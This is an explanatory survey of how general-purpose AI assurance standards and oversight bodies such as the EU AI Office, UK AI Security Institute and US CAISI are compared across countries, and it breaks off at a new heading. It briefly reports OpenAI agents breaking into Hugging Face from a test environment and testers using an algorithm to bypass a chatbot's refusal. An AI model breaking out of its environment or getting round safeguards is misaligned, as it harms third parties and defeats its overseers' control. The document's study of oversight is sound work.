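# How assurance standards and oversight institutions for general-purpose AI are compared across countries

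## What is being compared, and at what level

General-purpose AI (GPAI) is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of task. One model may write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions, and other companies build products on it. An assurance standard sets out in writing what a developer must show about its model, by what method and to what threshold. An oversight institution checks developers and their models. Governments have created many of both since the European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act in 2024, and these differ between jurisdictions. An EU regulator can demand access to a model and fine its developer. California mostly requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and forbids them to mislead the public about this. A UK government institute tests models with the companies' consent.

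Comparing assurance standards and oversight institutions for general-purpose AI across countries is a young field that borrows from comparative law, accounting and product certification, and it has no agreed vocabulary yet. Two researchers can disagree about the same pair of countries merely because one of them uses "audit" or "frontier" more narrowly, so it helps to define the terms before comparing countries.

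### Models, systems and the frontier

The legal term comes from the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. A GPAI system is an AI system that is based on such a model and can serve many purposes, directly or as part of another system. Roughly, the model is the trained network with its numerical weights, and the system is the product around it, with its interface, filters and tools. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In its guidance, the Commission notes that an agent typically contains a GPAI model and counts as an AI system because it has an interface.

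Generality is hard to measure, so the EU uses proxies. The Act's recitals, quoted in the European Commission's FAQ, treat a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, meaning without a human labelling the examples. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* add technical criteria, including an indicative figure of 10^23 arithmetic operations used in training (training compute). The law firm Freshfields stresses that this figure is only indicative. A speech-transcription model above it is not GPAI, while a broadly competent model below it may be. *General-purpose AI models*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts GPAI with a model that only spots faulty components on a production line. Elsewhere, binding rules mostly leave GPAI undefined, as Schwab, Naidoo and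 colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper on places that host no frontier developer.

The distinction between model and system helps determine which duties each company has. Suppose a laboratory trains a model, a software firm uses it to build a tool that sorts job applications, and a bank buys the tool. Under the EU's AI Act, the laboratory is the provider of a GPAI model. The software firm is a downstream provider whose duties depend on how the tool is used, and the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. The bank is a deployer. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and GPAI models according to their capabilities.

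These roles can change. If the software firm retrains the model using more than a third of the original training compute, it becomes a GPAI provider itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. It normally has to document only what it changed, but if the original model carried systemic risk, the firm takes on the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission. A comparison that records only whether a country requires testing will miss the difference between a country that places that duty on the software firm and one that places it on the laboratory.

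Frontier AI is the most capable part of GPAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it by performance, as models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. Legislators have preferred to define it by training compute, which developers can estimate in advance and which avoids disputes over benchmarks.

The EU's Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so carries systemic risk. This threshold is a proxy for capability, and a model below it can still qualify on other evidence. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) instead makes the compute threshold part of its definition of a frontier model, which is a foundation model (broad training data, general output, many possible tasks)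 trained with more than 10^26 operations. The legal database AGORA, in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists the bill as enacted on 29 September 2025. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers whose revenues, together with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The California Department of Technology must review these definitions annually and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

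The EU therefore presumes systemic risk in a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, while California does not class the same model as a frontier model. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold on its own misses capable models, and that the company has proposed 10^25 since June (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish added that, because of reliance on the higher threshold, regulation did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing models.

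Other simple metrics have the same weakness. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A legal threshold is best read as showing who the rules cover on a given date, because the level of capability that a fixed threshold implies changes over time.

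### Reliability, safety and security

ISO, the international standards organisation, and NIST, the US government's standards institute, share a vocabulary for the properties a requirement can address. A system is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. It is safe if it does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment, and secure if it prevents unauthorised access and use. For example, a model that writes working attack code whenever asked is reliable but unsafe. If a model always refuses such requests but its weights are stored on a poorly protected server, it may be safe in ordinary use, but it is not secure, and anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals away.

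Reliability figures are comparable only when they come from similar test conditions. A failure rate from short English conversations cannot be compared directly with one from week-long agent tasks, although both measure reliability.

Brundage and colleagues broaden "safety" to include deliberate misuse, and reserve "security" for protecting the AI system, the infrastructure around it and users' data. Help with a cyberattack is therefore a safety problem under their definitions, even though the victim would call it a security problem. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangers of this kind, but uses "security" in its name.

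### What can happen to a claim

Nobody can check a developer's claim that its model "will not help with a serious cyberattack" unless it is clear whether the user is a beginner or a professional, whether the filters are on or have been bypassed, and how much damage counts as serious. An assurance standard specifies these details in advance. It might require that a skilled tester with two weeks and the released version of the model fail to take over a simulated company network.

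Evaluation measures how a model performs but does not yet judge the result. For example, a team sets the model to work on the simulated network and records how far it gets, say four steps out of nine. Verification is narrower. It checks whether a specific claim is true, for example that the developer ran the test it reports, used the version it released, and got the score it published. This division comes from Brundage and colleagues, who use "assessment" to cover both.

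An audit is broader: under their definition, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor of the cyberattack claim would read the test logs, but also interview the staff who watch for misuse, find out who is allowed to switch the filters off, and examine how the company protects the weights. This broader scope is meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which a sound result for one component is mistaken for a result about the whole company.

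Conformity assessment compares the evidence with each requirement of a standard to determine whether the model meets the standard. Either the developer or an outside body may do this. The AI Act defines conformity assessment more narrowly, covering only the requirements for high-risk AI systems, so a claim about a GPAI model cannot go through conformity assessment in the Act's sense, although it can in the ordinary sense used in standards.

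In certification, an outside body confirms a positive assessment result by issuing a certificate with a stated scope and usually an expiry date. Accreditation happens one level up, where an accreditation body assesses the certifier rather than the model and recognises it as competent to run, say, network-intrusion tests. This upper level had yet to be built for frontier AI in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues recommended a tiered accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms.

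Assurance means all of these activities together, and the evidence they produce, to the extent that they justify confidence in the claim. Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, defines it as assessing and communicating whether a model or system is trustworthy. Some proposals would use levels to grade how much confidence the evidence justifies.

People in the field disagree on where audit stops and assurance begins. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws on accounting to distinguish them. In its definition, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after release, to find problems, while assurance also covers the process behind the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. The interview with the misuse staff would then count as assurance, but Brundage and colleagues would call it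 part of an audit. Both usages are defensible, and the number of countries that "require audits" depends on which one is used.

Schwab and colleagues faced a similar difficulty because legal texts often combine evaluation and verification. They coded the two as one area but noted the type of mechanism on each record, so later readers can separate them.

### Who does the checking

A regulator can compel AI providers to comply with its rules. The European Commission, for example, acts through what the EU AI Act calls the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

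An evaluation institute is a technical government body that tests models. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues mapped lacks the power to act on what it finds. Even so, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers have fixed safety problems that the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in pre-release testing.

A standards body such as ISO writes requirements but does not check whether anyone meets them. Strictly, it is not an oversight institution, but a comparison has to include it because regulators and certifiers work from its standards. An accreditation body supervises the organizations that check compliance. Courts and consumer agencies can also act, using general powers over false statements and harm to customers that long predate general-purpose AI.

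California shows how much can depend on these general powers. The legislative analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". The bill sets no particular standard for what developers disclose, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million. Even this ban may not cover the cyberattack claim, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not help to a human hacker. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which someone looking for a dedicated AI regulator would probably overlook.

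### Four layers

A comparison can look at four layers of a national system, meaning one jurisdiction's rules, standards and institutions taken together. Rules are what the texts require. Capacity is the legal powers, staff and access to models that the institutions have. Practice is what developers and authorities do. Outcomes are the resulting changes in models and in harms.

Norvia, an invented country, has a law that requires every frontier model to undergo an independent test before release, with a fine of 5 per cent of turnover for non-compliance. Norvia therefore ranks near the top of any comparison of rules. The law also creates an authority with a right to full model access. After two years the authority has filled thirty of its sixty posts, so Norvia does passably on capacity.

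In those two years developers released eleven models in Norvia. The authority asked for access to two of them, was limited to a week of ordinary user queries each time, published no findings and fined nobody. It accepted the developers' own safety reports as the independent test for the other nine. Anyone who reads only the statute will rank Norvia above a neighbour that has no such law but whose institute tests every major model before release and gets faults repaired.

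The EU is a real example of why the first two layers need to be read separately. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the Commission's new powers began. Whether that is too few depends on how many models they must examine and how much outside testing they can buy.

Outcomes matter most but are the hardest to interpret. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but caution that such monitors are incomplete. The rise could come from worse behaviour, more use or more diligent reporting. A difficulty specific to GPAI is that the same few models are sold in many countries, so a drop in harm in one country may have nothing to do with that country's own rules.

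### What makes two systems comparable

A fair comparison looks at rules that apply to the same kind of thing. A duty on models above 10^25 operations, a duty on companies with revenues over $500 million and a duty on recruitment tools cover different things, even if all three use the words "risk assessment". Whether a model has been released also matters. The EU's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using frontier models inside the company. Tests with the same name can also differ in content. Dias gives the example of a widely used benchmark for social bias that omits caste, so assessors in India had to adapt it heavily or write new ones.

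Comparisons also need to use the same date for every jurisdiction. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but amendments removed the requirement before the bill became law. A researcher who coded the earlier text would wrongly record an audit requirement for California. Schwab and colleagues therefore used a single cut-off, 30 July 2026, for all twenty jurisdictions. The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect three days later, so the dataset can include the EU's rules but not any use of those powers. Evidence about models goes out of date faster than evidence about law. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it.

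Comparisons also depend on the unit of counting. If one country puts everything into a single long act and another spreads the same duties over ten short guidelines, a count of documents would put the second far ahead. Schwab and colleagues make this complaint about existing inventories. The OECD's AI Policy Navigator, which profiles 89 states, often records which instruments a state has and their status, but not what duties they impose, on whom, or with what legal force. Schwab and colleagues instead use the provision as their unit, by default creating one record per section of an instrument and labeling it with every area of governance it touches.

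A comparison also has to record absence explicitly, because an empty cell can mean that a country has no such rule or that nobody looked. Schwab and colleagues entered a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had searched every class of official source, using the same list of terms in the source's language, and an outside expert had seen the result without naming a further instrument. Where they could not complete the search, they wrote "coverage uncertain". They present a confirmed absence as the result of a defined search, not as proof that the rule exists nowhere in the country's law. They left out defence and national security because states often do not publish those rules, and a researcher cannot tell a secret rule from a missing one. Differences in vocabulary can also produce false absences. Most of the practitioners whom Dias interviewed in Asia, Latin America and Africa said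 that "AI assurance" is not a common term there, and that the work is done under names like "responsible AI" or "AI compliance".

How strictly these conditions must hold depends on who is comparing and for what decision. A government deciding whether to recognise another country's tests, instead of requiring models to repeat them, needs to know how the foreign institute works and with what access and skill. It will learn little about this from the foreign statute.

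Developers compare countries' rules to plan compliance, so exact thresholds and dates matter most to them. They also need to judge how far the strictest rules will spread. Schwab and colleagues report two opposed views. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, which is cheap. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and a separate version for each market would cost so much that companies signing the code will follow it worldwide.

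Scientific panels that inform states are not tied to a single decision. Their readers want to know which arrangements reduce harm, so the panels depend on the outcomes layer, which has the least data.

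## Case studies of oversight institutions

Much of what researchers know about AI oversight bodies comes from case studies. A researcher picks a few institutions, describes each under the same headings, and looks for groups that share several features. This method suits a field with only a dozen or so institutions, nearly all founded since late 2023, because it does not need a large sample.

Seven headings cover most of what a reader would want to know about an oversight institution. The legal basis is the statute, order or ministerial decision behind the body, which determines who can change or abolish it. The mandate is its list of tasks. The power to obtain information covers documents, staff interviews and access to the model itself, which may range from sending ordinary queries to reading source code. The power to act on findings covers orders, fines and bans. Independence can be limited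 by the body's reliance on the ministers above it or on the companies it tests. The sixth heading is staff and budget, and the seventh is publication, meaning how much outsiders learn about the body's work. Most of these headings belong to the layers of rules and capacity. Publication gives a partial view of practice, and none of the headings measures outcomes.

### The first wave

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) made early use of case studies in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They surveyed seven jurisdictions and based their definition of a first-wave institute on three of them, the UK, the US and Japan. The British government acted first. It announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around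 the time of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November. The US announced its own institute that month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

Araujo and colleagues found that all three bodies were technical institutions inside government, had mandates limited to the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers. Their technical focus helped with hiring. The US institute recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the UK institute recruited the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. Being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, because a company that refused a request risked a stricter law later.

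The institutes also shared three core functions: research, standards and cooperation. Testing models for dangerous capabilities was part of all three. Researchers developed the tests, the tests informed guidelines and protocols, and institutes could exchange the results.

The AI safety institutes in the UK, the US and Japan shared a name but did different kinds of work. By autumn 2024, only the UK institute, which was close to a laboratory, had published substantial work on specific evaluations. It had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, could act autonomously and had weak safeguards. It had also released Inspect, a free software framework for running such tests. The US institute, which had about a dozen staff and was closer to a standards office, had published detailed plans and draft guidance on managing misuse. Japan's institute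 had said that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to build on other institutes' work.

Araujo and colleagues also collected criticisms. Some researchers objected that developers can game the tests, and that testing a model in isolation shows little about its effects in a hospital or a school. Others thought the institutes duplicated work done by existing standards bodies, or worried that institutes would lose their impartiality by working so closely with companies.

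### Renamed and newer institutes

The first wave of institutes kept its original form for little more than a year. In 2025 the UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* lists the institute's partners as the Home Office, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. It also describes a new team focused on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

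The US changed its institute more than the UK did. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mission, as quoted on the personal blog hey.paris, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Both institutes are still technical, governmental and without regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues treated the safety mandate as equally fundamental, but it has shifted towards national security in the UK and towards security and competitiveness in the US.

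Newer institutes are harder to describe because some consist mainly of an announcement. In April 2024, Canada's government pledged C$50 million for an institute but did not say over what period it would be spent. The personal blog veda.ng (2026), which collects budget and staffing figures second-hand, found no clear public record of the spending. India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. The closest budget line veda.ng found is 204.6 million rupees for "Safe & Trusted AI", about 0.2 per cent of the national AI programme.

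In November 2025, Australia announced an AI institute with A$29.9 million in funding, due to open in early 2026. The blog hey.paris doubts how much the institute can prevent, because Australia has no frontier developer. Testing a model before it reaches Australian users would often mean testing one that is already on sale elsewhere. The blog suggests a narrower task, such as checking how well models handle Indigenous names and regional accents.

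Most of these bodies, though not India's, represent their countries in an international network that governments launched at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the ten initial members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Under the founding statement, members aim for a common understanding of AI safety and compatible technical work. They may share research, develop good practice and exchange tests, and they have since tested models jointly. Australia and Kenya joined before saying whether they would set up an institute, so membership is a poor sign of capacity. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

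### The European AI Office

According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the European Commission established the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the AI Act came into force. The Office's powers come from the Act. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a note for the European Parliament, explains that the Office has sole authority over the rules for general-purpose AI models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems.

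The European AI Office is legally part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. Its staff answer to commissioners who also deal with Washington on trade and want a European AI industry. The Office itself both regulates and promotes AI. Of the six units listed on the Commission's *European AI Office* page, one handles regulation and compliance, one handles AI safety, and the other four mostly promote research, innovation and the use of AI. A scientific panel provides some outside expertise, but the Commission selects its members.

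*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers over developers as a sequence of three steps.

1. The Office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and other compliance material.
2. If that is not enough, or if the scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through a programming interface or to the source code, and can fine a company that refuses.
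3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to comply, to reduce the risk, or in the extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before the second and third steps, the Office may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. EU competition law has a similar procedure. McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

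Counts of the European AI Office's staff differ partly because some cover the whole Office and others a single unit. *The European AI Office*, on data.europa.eu, reported more than 100 experts across the Office a year after its June 2024 launch. The Commission's page gives more than 125. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the Parliament the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. In late July 2026, Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit, and McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. In August it was recruiting about 40 contract staff for enforcement, possibly for the same posts. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the safety unit still had only about 40 people in October.

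Critics think this is too few. The non-profit Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise GPAI alone by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units, and that at least two employees had left for the UK institute within a year. The commonly cited figure of €46.5 million is for setting up the Office and is not an annual budget.

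The Office's workload may also grow. Amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would have it supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, as well as AI within very large online platforms. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the package in May 2026. The Office mainly publishes codes of practice, guidelines and templates, so outsiders learn much more about its expectations than its findings.

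### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory basis, so ministers could change its task or close it without new legislation. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give it statutory powers, the minister Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that the government's legislative programme of May 2026 contains no AI bill.

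The UK's AI Security Institute has a mandate to understand the risks of frontier AI. Narayan (2026), in the ministerial answer *Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as working with the national security community as well as with companies. It gets access to unreleased models by agreement and has no power to issue orders. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which four experts asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients needed to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm to get past the refusal.

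The AI Security Institute's main strength is its resources. It reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding each financial year and priority access to computing. In 2024, CSIS put the institute's budget at about £50 million a year, already far above the budgets of its counterparts.

Independence is less straightforward. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI and used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and the chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. People with this background know how a frontier company works and what to ask it for. They also come from the same small professional community as the people whose systems they now test, which raises the usual concern about capture, although none of this is evidence that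 anyone softened a finding.

The institute publishes more than its counterparts, but not everything. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that month, drew on two years of tests and, according to hey.paris, showed models' success rate on cybersecurity tasks rising from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. Companies that grant access voluntarily can negotiate over what becomes public, so the published tests may not be a fair sample of the institute's findings.

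### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce. Its predecessor began under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others wrote to Congress asking it to establish the institute in statute before the end of the year. Three months later President Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI directives, and the institute became CAISI in June 2025. hey.paris attributes the change of mission to the lack of a statute and advises Australia to establish its own institute in law. If a statute had set the institute's mission, changing it would have required a vote in Congress.

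According to veda.ng's summary of NIST's description, CAISI now writes voluntary standards, runs unclassified tests of cyber and biological risk, assesses both American models and those of "adversary" countries, and opposes foreign rules that it considers burdensome to US companies. The last task makes it hard for CAISI to claim independence from industry, since it must promote the commercial interests of some of the companies it tests.

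The US AI Safety Institute relied on agreements with developers for access to their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that gave it access to major new models before release, and its director at the time, Elizabeth Kelly, told CSIS that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with it on tests. In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, ideally before the models are released to the public. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the framework to an executive order of 2 June and reports that talks on next steps had begun. The framework makes pre-release testing more official, but participation is voluntary.

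The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to veda.ng. Up to $10 million of this is regular funding, and the rest comes from a government loan spread over two years. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027. There is no public headcount for CAISI comparable to the British one.

The CAISI evaluations that veda.ng lists for 2026 cover only Chinese models, namely DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, jointly with the UK institute, Kimi K3. This may be partly because anyone can download and test a model with open weights, while an unreleased American model comes with a confidentiality agreement. As a result, readers can learn more from CAISI about foreign models than about the domestic ones to which it has privileged access.

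### China

No single body in China matches the template. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led work on the 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public and has legal powers over the companies that provide them. A standards committee, TC260, sets technical requirements. According to Araujo and colleagues, its guidance on testing the output of generative models covers ethnic discrimination, the disclosure of trade secrets and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. In the same guidance, the committee tells companies to watch for long-term risks, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but does not require specific measures against them.

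The third element is a set of research organisations that meet with foreign institutes. Araujo and colleagues came across a Chinese AI Safety Network in 2024, found little information about it and few links to government, and did not include it in their category of institutes. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities and institutes presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association is a coalition with no regulatory authority.

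China's system includes both the association, which has no powers, and the Cyberspace Administration, which is a strong regulator. A case study of only one of them would be accurate about that body but would not describe the system. China is also outside the international network and has argued for cooperation through the United Nations, so studies that draw their cases from the network omit it.

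### Korea, Japan and Singapore

Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research organisation. The country's 2026 AI budget of 10.1 trillion won, which reports sometimes attribute to the institute, is for industrial policy. veda.ng could not find a separate operating budget or headcount for the institute.

Japan's institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry. Its tasks are to survey AI safety, examine evaluation methods and help create standards. It has about 23 staff, and the government has said it will double the institute's size and budget.

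In 2024, Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The institute has since released Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing language models, and Singapore has hosted meetings to agree on research priorities. The institute reportedly receives S$10 million a year.

The published figures for all these bodies look like this:

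| Institution | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Over 140, of whom over 40 in the safety unit, 2026 (Agence Europe) | €46.5m for set-up, 2024 (Araujo and colleagues) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff, 2026 (AI Security Institute) | £66m a year (AI Security Institute) |
| US CAISI | None published | About $15m, fiscal year 2026 (veda.ng) |
| Japan | About 23, 2026 (veda.ng) | No clear figure |
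| Singapore | No clear figure | S$10m a year, 2026 (veda.ng) |
| Korea | No clear figure | No separate figure |
| Canada | No clear figure | C$50m pledged, 2024 (CSIS) |
| Australia | No clear figure | A$29.9m committed, 2025 (hey.paris) |
| India | No clear figure | 204.6m rupees, as a ceiling (veda.ng) |
| China | No clear figure | No clear figure |

The money column mixes annual budgets, set-up costs and pledges with no end date, so a ranking based on it would be wrong. The British figure is reliable because the institute publishes it. The figures for Japan and Singapore come from write-ups that veda.ng repeats, so they deserve less weight.

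### How the choice of cases shapes the result

Araujo and colleagues chose three bodies that grew out of the Bletchley process and found that none had regulatory powers. This finding partly reflects their selection. The European AI Office opened at about the same time, had a safety unit, planned to evaluate models and represented the EU among the institutes. Araujo and colleagues treated it separately because its mandate was broader and stronger. If they had included it, the lack of regulatory powers could not have been a defining trait. They acknowledged this and called their account a simplified snapshot.

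Other selections of institutions produce other types. CSIS compared the network's members and found them mostly similar, with budgets around $10 million, 20 to 30 staff at the more established institutes, and seven common functions. veda.ng sorted much the same bodies by what they can do to a company and identified three jobs: measuring, standardising and enforcing. Among the network's members, only the EU enforces, though the Chinese regulator, which is outside the network, also has legal powers. It is safer to choose cases by function, such as deciding whether a model may stay on the market, and then look for whoever performs it in each country, whatever they are called.

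A second weakness is that formal powers reveal little about their use. Until 2 August 2026 the European AI Office could only ask providers to cooperate; from that date it could compel them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. A list of its powers could not have shown whether that would take three weeks or three years. Christoph looks for an indication of future enforcement in the Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of those rules taking effect, but its early cases brought no fines in the first year.

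An oversight body's powers can also fail to cover the period before a model's release. The AI Act generally exempts testing done in that period, so when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment in July 2026, it was unclear how far the Act applied. The UK institute has no powers, yet it often examines models before release, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed governments. Anthropic also offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency before the AI Office's power to demand access had taken effect. No one could have predicted these outcomes from a table of legal powers, so a good case study has to cover separately the access a body is entitled to and the access it gets.

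### Should the tester also enforce?

The British and American institutes test models but do not enforce rules, while the European AI Office does both. Supporters of separating the two roles argue that a company will show more to people who cannot punish it. An engineer who explains a worrying result to a visiting scientist may get help with it, but if the visitor can open an investigation, the company's lawyers will want to attend and the engineer will answer only the question asked. Araujo and colleagues add that institutes without regulatory powers avoided much of the procedure and political conflict that come with those powers, and could stay small and quick.

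There is some evidence for this. The UK and US institutes obtained access to unreleased models without any law requiring it, and large developers lobbied to make the US institute permanent. But Araujo and colleagues also suggest that companies may cooperate because refusal would invite regulation. If so, access should weaken where the threat of regulation becomes less believable. Access has continued even though no bill is in sight in Britain and the US administration opposes most regulation, which slightly favours the first explanation. The companies might equally be cooperating because of EU regulation, or because they value free expert testing.

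Voluntary access may also be limited. OECD's *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay, notes that a thorough evaluation can require more than queries through a programming interface. Testers may need to look inside the model or examine a version that the developer has not yet trained to refuse dangerous requests. The EU's legal guarantee of access matters most when a company would prefer not to give that kind of access.

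Critics of separation reply that it leaves findings without consequences. veda.ng writes that, of the three jobs, only enforcement "changes a lab's week". An institute can report a fault, and the company can release the model anyway. This criticism goes too far for everyday cases, because developers have repaired faults that the UK and US institutes found, and a repair that takes a few days of engineering needs no legal threat. The objection is much stronger where the remedy would put the company at a disadvantage, such as delaying a launch while competitors go ahead. As of early August 2026, veda.ng knew of no case in which any of these bodies had forced a delay of a Western frontier model, including the AI Office, whose powers had only just begun.

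The European procedure is meant to preserve some candour within an enforcement system. The structured dialogue lets a company explain its testing and safeguards before the Office demands access, and binding commitments let it settle without a finding of guilt. It is still unknown whether engineers will speak freely in a dialogue that can end in a fine. Another design would keep the tester and the regulator as separate bodies and let the tester pass serious findings to the regulator. The rule for passing them on would be difficult to set. Companies will treat the tester as the regulator if it must report everything, but a ban on reporting would force the regulator to act without the best evidence in the country.

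An office that can fine a company 3 per cent of its turnover, but cannot tell whether a reported test score is true, depends on the company much as a voluntary institute does. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three civil society groups, with researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the means to verify such claims, for example about computing power and test results.

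## Coding what national laws and guidance require

Researchers code legal texts to show what several hundred clauses in twenty countries require of a developer. They divide each law or guideline into small pieces and record the same facts about each piece: who must act, what they must do, by when, and what happens if they fail. Other people can then count and filter the results and check them against the original wording. A case study can describe one regulator in more depth, but it cannot easily cover this many clauses.

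In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published a clause-by-clause mapping of what national laws and guidance require for GPAI, the first to their knowledge. It covers 101 instruments, including statutes, decrees, regulators' guidance, national strategies and bills that have not passed.

### From a legal text to a row of data

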